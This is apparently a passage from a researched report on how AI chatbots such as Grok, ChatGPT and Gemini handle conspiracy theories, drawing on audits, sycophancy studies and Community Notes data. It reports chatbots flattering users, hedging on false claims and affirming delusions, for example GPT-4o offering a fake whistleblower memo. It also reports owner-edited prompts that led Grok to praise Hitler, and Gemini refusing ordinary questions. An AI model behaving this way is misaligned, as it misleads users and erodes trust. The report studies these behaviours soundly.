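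Grok's answers can vary much more during breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users repeatedly asking Grok about an AI-generated video of a damaged airport. In some answers Grok placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. In others it attributed the damage to a real missile attack on Israel's main airport, so anyone who wanted to believe the video could find a reply to quote.

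Other people argue with Grok but may still accept what it tells them. Participants in the debunking trials also argued, and their belief fell on average.

Requests on X are public, so researchers could classify the people who make them by what they repost, as Seki and colleagues did with anti-vaccine users, and check whether they keep sharing a claim after Grok labels it false. None of the studies described here did so, and none of their records identifies members of conspiracy communities. Debunkbot.com collects visitors' answers about one theory but not about the groups they belong to. The studies of X sort users by party, stated interests or how often they appear, so they can't show what share of a conspiracy community has ever asked an AI to check anything.

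### Grok and the supply of Community Notes

People who ask Grok might otherwise have requested, written or rated a Community Note. Indicator describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project participation without it. Over the next three months, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes. They can't show that Grok caused it, but they suspect AI assistants are replacing notes more than complementing them.

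The three-month baseline is short and probably covered Trump's return to office, when there may have been unusually many posts to correct. The volunteer system also had its own problems. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds weaknesses in how it recruits and keeps note writers. Mantzarlis, who worked on that study, wrote in Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* that volunteers were showing signs of fatigue and that Grok could speed the decline.

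In Wack and Warren's data, contributors wrote about 1.05 million notes in 2024, 810,000 in 2025, and 877,000 in the first nine months of 2026. AI writers joined in September 2025, which probably explains part of the increase in 2026. Miller and colleagues found that AI writing increases the yield of displayed notes, so X wouldn't necessarily display fewer notes if human volunteers left for Grok.

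A shift from notes to Grok would still change who sees corrections. Grok covers far more posts than notes do. Of the 29,294 posts that people questioned in Wack and Warren's main sample, only 3.3 percent had a displayed note, and there were about 30 Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. Grok was also faster, since the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. But everyone who sees a post can read its note, while Grok's reply reaches only a few dozen people. If Grok drew volunteers away from notes, readers who ask questions would benefit, but the rest would see fewer corrections. Those other readers probably include most convinced believers, who have little reason to ask.

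Questions people ask Grok also guide the AI note writers, so one person's question can lead to a correction that many people see.

### Reach multiplied by effect

The average change in a community's belief is the share of members who engage with a correction times the average change among those who engage. If belief falls by 12 points among those who engage, the community's average falls by 0.14 points when 1.2 percent of members engage and by 2.4 points when 20 percent do.

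| Share who engage | Community's average fall if belief drops 12 points among them | Community's average fall if belief drops 6 points among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1.2% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 |

These inputs come from different settings, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 1.2 percent is the published Facebook figure, and the 0.16 percent is its corrected upper limit. Neither counts people who read a debunking post without commenting. The 12-point effect comes from paid American participants who talked with GPT-4 Turbo, and the effect was roughly 6 points among those who considered their theory most important. The 20 percent figure is hypothetical.

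The calculation also assumes that people who choose to engage respond like people whom researchers assigned to do so. But volunteers may be easier to persuade because they already have doubts, or harder because they came to win an argument, as some visitors to debunkbot.com apparently did.

Even so, reach has much more room to grow than persuasiveness. An AI that took everyone it talked to from 80 points to zero would lower the community's average by slightly less than one point at 1.2 percent engagement. A 12-point effect at 20 percent engagement would lower it by 2.4 points.

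The average change in a community can be small even when a few people change their minds a lot. In a community of 100,000, 1.2 percent is 1,200 people. In the first experiment of the 2024 trial, the share of participants who ended up below the midpoint was 25 percentage points higher after a debunking dialogue than after the control conversation. If the same happened among these 1,200 people, about 300 would come to think their theory more likely false than true, and the change would barely show in a survey of the community.

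## Tests of what chatbots tell people who believe conspiracy theories

In the debunking trials, researchers instructed an AI to argue against the participant's theory. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, so someone who asks one about chemtrails may get a correction, a vague survey of opinions or encouragement.

Audits test how chatbots answer questions about conspiracy theories. Researchers put the same questions to several chatbots, often posing as someone who is curious about a theory or believes it, and sort the answers by written rules. No believers take part, so an audit can't show whether believers would ask these questions or accept the answers.

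### Seven chatbots and nine theories

*Just Asking Questions* is the most detailed audit of what chatbots say about conspiracy theories. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology in Australia collected the answers in November 2024, and the paper appeared in November 2025. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, and Grok-2 Mini in its standard version and a jokey "Fun Mode". Companies have since replaced these models, so the results describe older chatbots rather than current ones.

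The researchers wrote to the chatbots as a "casually curious" person who has heard a claim and wants to know more. Five of the theories were old and widely debunked: chemtrails, a plot to kill Kennedy, 9/11 as an inside job, Barack Obama's supposed birth in Kenya, and the Great Replacement, a supposed plan to replace white populations. Four were claims in the news at the time: that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that Donald Trump had staged the July 2024 attempt on his life, and that he or his advisers had rigged the 2024 election. Some questions were neutral, while others were worded as if the theory were true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?").

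The researchers coded each answer for ten features, and an answer could have several. They recorded whether the chatbot described the theory, countered it with facts, pointed to reliable sources, avoided the question, stayed non-committal or gave the theory the same standing as the established account. They also recorded whether it expressed empathy or disapproval, played down the theory's seriousness or encouraged the user to investigate further. Two coders agreed well on every feature except disapproval, so the results for disapproval are less certain.

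The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 73 percent of answers to neutral questions and 78 percent of answers to leading ones. Perplexity did so most consistently and usually cited reliable sources. Copilot often gave the facts without sources.

Gemini often declined to answer, especially on politics, and suggested a Google search instead, which avoids spreading the theory but doesn't correct it. The dataset seems to contain about 630 answers, or 90 per chatbot, so Gemini's 36 stock refusals make up about 40 percent of its answers.

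Grok did worst. Its standard version often countered a theory and then treated it as one of several reasonable views. Its Fun Mode replied that there was "evidence of smoke" when asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election. When asked about 9/11, it listed websites that promote the inside-job theory.

The answers also depended on the theory. Chatbots were firmest about 9/11, Obama's birth certificate, chemtrails and the hurricane. They showed the most disapproval of the racist theories, and even Fun Mode didn't hedge about claims that Israel was involved in 9/11. All of them were largely non-committal about the Kennedy assassination, and some recommended books and documentaries by conspiracy theorists.

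The researchers infer that companies build safeguards selectively and focus most on racism and national traumas. That is plausible, but auditors see only a chatbot's answers, not the reasons for them. Answers might also be firm about 9/11 because the training data contain thousands of rebuttals, and vague about Kennedy because the historical record is messier. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that a conspiracy had probably killed him. Some hedging on Kennedy is therefore reasonable, but recommending conspiracy theorists' documentaries is harder to defend.

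The researchers in the audit also asked each question only once, without following up. A convinced believer would probably argue back, and the researchers acknowledge that this could produce quite different answers.

### Why two tests from 2026 reach different verdicts

Two tests from the summer of 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether newer chatbots handle false claims reliably. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In mid-July, they put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. The questions covered 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, with one neutral and one leading question for each. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots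 rejected the premise.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR treated mixed answers as failures. For example, Meta AI repeated a false report that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

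Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was much more critical. From February 2026 its reporters asked chatbots about claims they were checking, just before publishing their articles, and asked again afterwards. They tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). In five months they recorded 39 major errors, such as identifying a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

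The type of claim explains much of the difference. Full Fact lists 33 errors that chatbots made before it published its articles, and 27 of them concerned pictures or video. To recognise a miscaptioned video, a chatbot has to work out where it was filmed, whereas most of the stories in NPR's test were written claims that fact-checkers had already rebutted. Several chatbots corrected themselves once Full Fact's articles were online, but Full Fact also lists six errors from after that, five of them repeated.

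NPR gives a success rate, but Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so its 39 errors could reflect a high or low failure rate. Full Fact asked only neutral questions, while half of NPR's were leading, so the wording probably doesn't explain the difference in their results.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's fact-checks were available to find. OpenAI objected that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, which is a fair point about a test of image recognition.

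NPR found that the AI summaries at the top of search results debunked false stories less often than chatbots did. Google's summaries usually debunked them, while those on Microsoft's Bing usually didn't. Many people see these summaries without choosing to consult an AI, so the summaries may reach believers who would never use a chatbot.

NewsGuard's own regular audits found worse results. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. But the chatbots also went from declining to answer 31 percent of the time to never declining, so corrections must have risen too, from 51 to 65 percent. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a failure rate of a little over 28 percent for 11 chatbots in January 2026. These audits are a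 harsher test than questions from a believer would be, because they include questions from someone who openly wants help spreading the claim.

Results can differ more between companies than between tests. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League published an index based on more than 25,000 conversations about antisemitic and extremist ideas (ADL, 2026). JNS, a Jewish news service, gives the scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. The index also tests how chatbots respond to requests for propaganda, such as talking points for Holocaust denial, so the scores don't measure corrections alone.

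NPR's July test is the most recent of these, and no audit of conspiracy theories appears to cover models released since then. Current models should handle old theories better than new propaganda, because many rebuttals of the old theories already exist, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 audit to check.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training on users' feedback encourages it, because people tend to prefer agreeable answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

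Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, measured how a user's confidence affects whether chatbots correct them. They gave 17 models false or controversial claims, including conspiracy theories, in English, French and Spanish. Some messages were tentative ("Could it be true that...") and others confident ("I firmly believe that..."). In ten models, confidence significantly reduced debunking, by up to 15 percent.

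This seems to conflict with *Just Asking Questions*, in which leading questions drew slightly firmer answers. But when a user asks why the CIA killed Kennedy, a model can correct the false premise without contradicting a belief the user has stated, whereas "I firmly believe" makes the claim personal. Committed believers presumably write more like the latter, so audits that imitate curious users may overstate how often believers get corrected.

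Le Jeune and colleagues also found that telling models to be brief made 11 of the 17 worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20 percent. A model can repeat a false claim in five words but may need several sentences to explain what is wrong with it. This is a problem on social media, where replies are usually short.

Chatbots can answer even neutral questions differently depending on what they have been told about the user. The campaign group Global Witness tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok with two invented users, one who trusted mainstream institutions and one with conspiratorial beliefs. The questions were about climate change, which neither user's description mentioned, according to the group's account in the AI Incident Database. The Nerve, a British news outlet, reports that Meta AI gave both users broadly the same answers, while ChatGPT's answers differed considerably and Grok's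 differed the most. Common Dreams (2025) quotes Grok calling people at a climate conference "globalist parasites" in a response to the conspiratorial user.

The test used only one user of each kind, but the result suggests a problem with audits, which researchers usually run from a new account or without one. Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, so a believer who has spent months discussing hidden plots may get a more agreeable answer than an auditor who asks the same question.

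### Long conversations

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond as a conversation continues. Another AI model played a troubled or suspicious user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Some conversations opened with conspiracy theories about vaccines, UFOs or control of the weather, and others with signs of mania or with pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded every reply for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as treating a delusion as true.

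In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake official denial. Even GPT-5 flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back.

The results also depended on how the researchers connected to the model. Most audits use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to the model. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the ordinary interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. So the companies were right that Full Fact's API tests may not match what ordinary users see, but API tests can make a model look either better or worse than it is in ordinary use.

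GPT-5's behaviour also changed while its name stayed the same. In August 2025, it showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good when tested through the API, but by October the ratio had reversed. An audit can go out of date within weeks, even if the model is still on sale.

Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 held with either grader. The exact ratios are less certain, and they cover conspiracy theories and mental illness together.

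### Whether agreement makes people more certain

An agreeable chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who updates their beliefs sensibly but treats the AI's examples as a fair sample of the evidence. The AI instead draws each example d from p(d|h*), the distribution expected if the user's hypothesis h* were true, rather than from p(d|true process), the distribution the world produces.

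Suppose a person gives a theory even odds, and each fact the AI selects is twice as likely to turn up if the theory is true as if it is false. After three such facts, the person will put the odds at eight to one in its favor, or about 89 percent, whether or not the theory is true. Someone who asks for strange details about the Kennedy assassination could become more certain in this way even if every detail is accurate.

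The researchers tested the idea by having people work out the rule behind number sequences with a chatbot's help. An unmodified GPT model behaved indistinguishably from one they had told to give confirming examples. Nobody has an emotional stake in a number rule, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works but doesn't measure how strong it is for a cherished belief.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares ordinary chatbots with versions told to be more sycophantic. On subjective tasks, the ordinary chatbots raised people's certainty by 0.13 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic versions raised it by 0.20. On tasks with a correct answer, both raised certainty about equally. The question of whether a government plotted a murder has a correct answer, but believers can't easily look it up, so it's unclear which result applies to them.

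A conversational style alone may make people less wary of a chatbot's errors. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 477 people asked a supposed health assistant a question and got a wrong answer. They found the answer more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when it claimed that ginger can beat chemotherapy. An icon warning of possible errors didn't reduce trust. Trust fell among people who clicked a button to check the answer, although they may already have been more sceptical.

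None of these experiments followed conspiracy believers through months of conversation with an agreeable chatbot. The results make it likely that sycophancy adds some certainty, but they don't show how much it adds for someone who is already nearly certain.

### Chatbots built for conspiracy-minded and partisan users

Making a chatbot that supports conspiracy theories takes little skill. A developer can give an existing model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. *Just Asking Questions* cites work by Modi and others in which mainstream models given such instructions produced false health claims, including that 5G causes infertility.

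*Wired* reported that in early 2024 the chatbots on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, included one called Arya, which Gab had instructed to treat the Holocaust as exaggerated, vaccines as harmful and the 2020 US election as rigged. Mike Adams, who runs the alternative-health site Natural News, offers a model called Enoch. He says he trained it on material about natural medicine and related subjects, which takes more work than writing instructions for a chatbot.

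In August 2025, Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, added an AI search tool that uses Perplexity's technology. Axios found that the tool relied heavily on conservative outlets. The tool is a partisan product rather than a conspiracy chatbot, but many people who believe that fraud decided the 2020 election use Truth Social.

There is little independent evidence on how many people use any of these tools, or whether they use them instead of ChatGPT or alongside it. Arya's existence shows that a believer can find an AI that agrees with them, but it isn't evidence that many believers do.

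The owners of mainstream assistants may also want them to give particular answers. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53 percent of the time. Someone who relied on one of these chatbots to check such claims would miss about half the corrections, probably without knowing it.

### When a favoured assistant contradicts its users

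Even an assistant built for a community sometimes contradicts it. The known examples are individual cases, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

Soon after Truth Social's tool appeared, *The Washington Post* asked it about several of Trump's claims. It answered that the 2020 election had not been stolen and that tariffs were a tax on Americans. Restricting the tool's sources evidently wasn't enough to make its answers match his claims, perhaps because conservative outlets also report court rulings and economic data. So a user who distrusts fact-checkers could have received a correction from a Trump-branded tool, but it is unknown how such users reacted.

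The best-documented reactions are to Grok. In May 2025, it wrote in a reply that some Christians were troubled by Marjorie Taylor Greene's support for conspiracy theories such as QAnon. Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, responded that Grok was left-leaning and spread fake news. Public reactions like hers don't show whether other users quietly reconsidered their beliefs.

A chatbot's owner can also change its answers. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Elon Musk called the answer a major failure, accused Grok of parroting the media and promised to fix it. In early July, Musk's AI company, xAI, instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions that an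 update had restored.

Earlier, in May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing its system prompts. So an assistant that corrects its audience today may stop if its owner dislikes the corrections, and outsiders may learn of the change only from its answers.

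### How firmly an assistant should correct people

Chatbot designers risk sending a believer to a more agreeable chatbot if a correction is firm, and leaving the belief unchanged if it is soft. *Just Asking Questions* raises both concerns. It suggests that Gemini's refusals might end someone's interest or send them to Grok, and that Perplexity's plain rebuttals might give an open-minded person something to think about or push a suspicious one away.

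The researchers worry about firmness partly because of the backfire effect, which later experiments mostly failed to find. The risk that people leave is more serious, because it exists even if the correction works on everyone who reads it.

A rough calculation shows how much it would matter if users left. Suppose a firm correction lowers belief by 12 points among those who stay, while a soft one lowers it by only 4 but loses nobody. If everyone who leaves finds an AI that raises their belief by 12 points, the firm correction still lowers average belief more as long as fewer than a third of users leave. If those who leave just end the chat and their belief doesn't change, that limit rises to two-thirds.

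These figures resemble effects from the trials, but the share of believers who would leave a debunking dialogue is unknown. Paid participants rarely quit, while most visitors to debunkbot.com left early. Nobody has measured how many people go on to a chatbot that agrees with them.

An assistant can be firm without being rude. It can describe a believer's evidence fairly, concede what is true in it and still put its conclusion in the first sentence. Meta AI's softer answer left its caveat until the sixth paragraph, and many readers will have stopped by then. Full Fact's examples suggest that assistants should be much less certain about breaking news, such as a video that appeared this morning, than about the moon landings.

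The companies' published rules have moved towards plainer correction. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. It included a section on not trying to change anyone's mind. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. After the assistant has given the scientific view once, the preferred reply is that everyone is entitled to their beliefs. OpenAI said the right behaviour in this case was disputable. In February 2025, it replaced that guidance with a section on seeking the truth together, which tells models not to be sycophantic.

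When NPR asked about its results in 2026, OpenAI cited the Model Spec's guidance to provide "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. OpenAI reorganised the document that October around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, names faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation and lists honesty and transparency among the other values. These values can conflict when someone asks only for evidence that the moon landings were faked.

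Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be balanced on questions where informed people disagree. Where the evidence is clear, as it is that the Earth is round, Claude should say so plainly even if some people won't like it. xAI has told Grok, in published instructions, to seek the truth and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well supported. Those instructions allow Grok to correct a conspiracy theory, but they leave a lot to the model's judgement of what counts as support.
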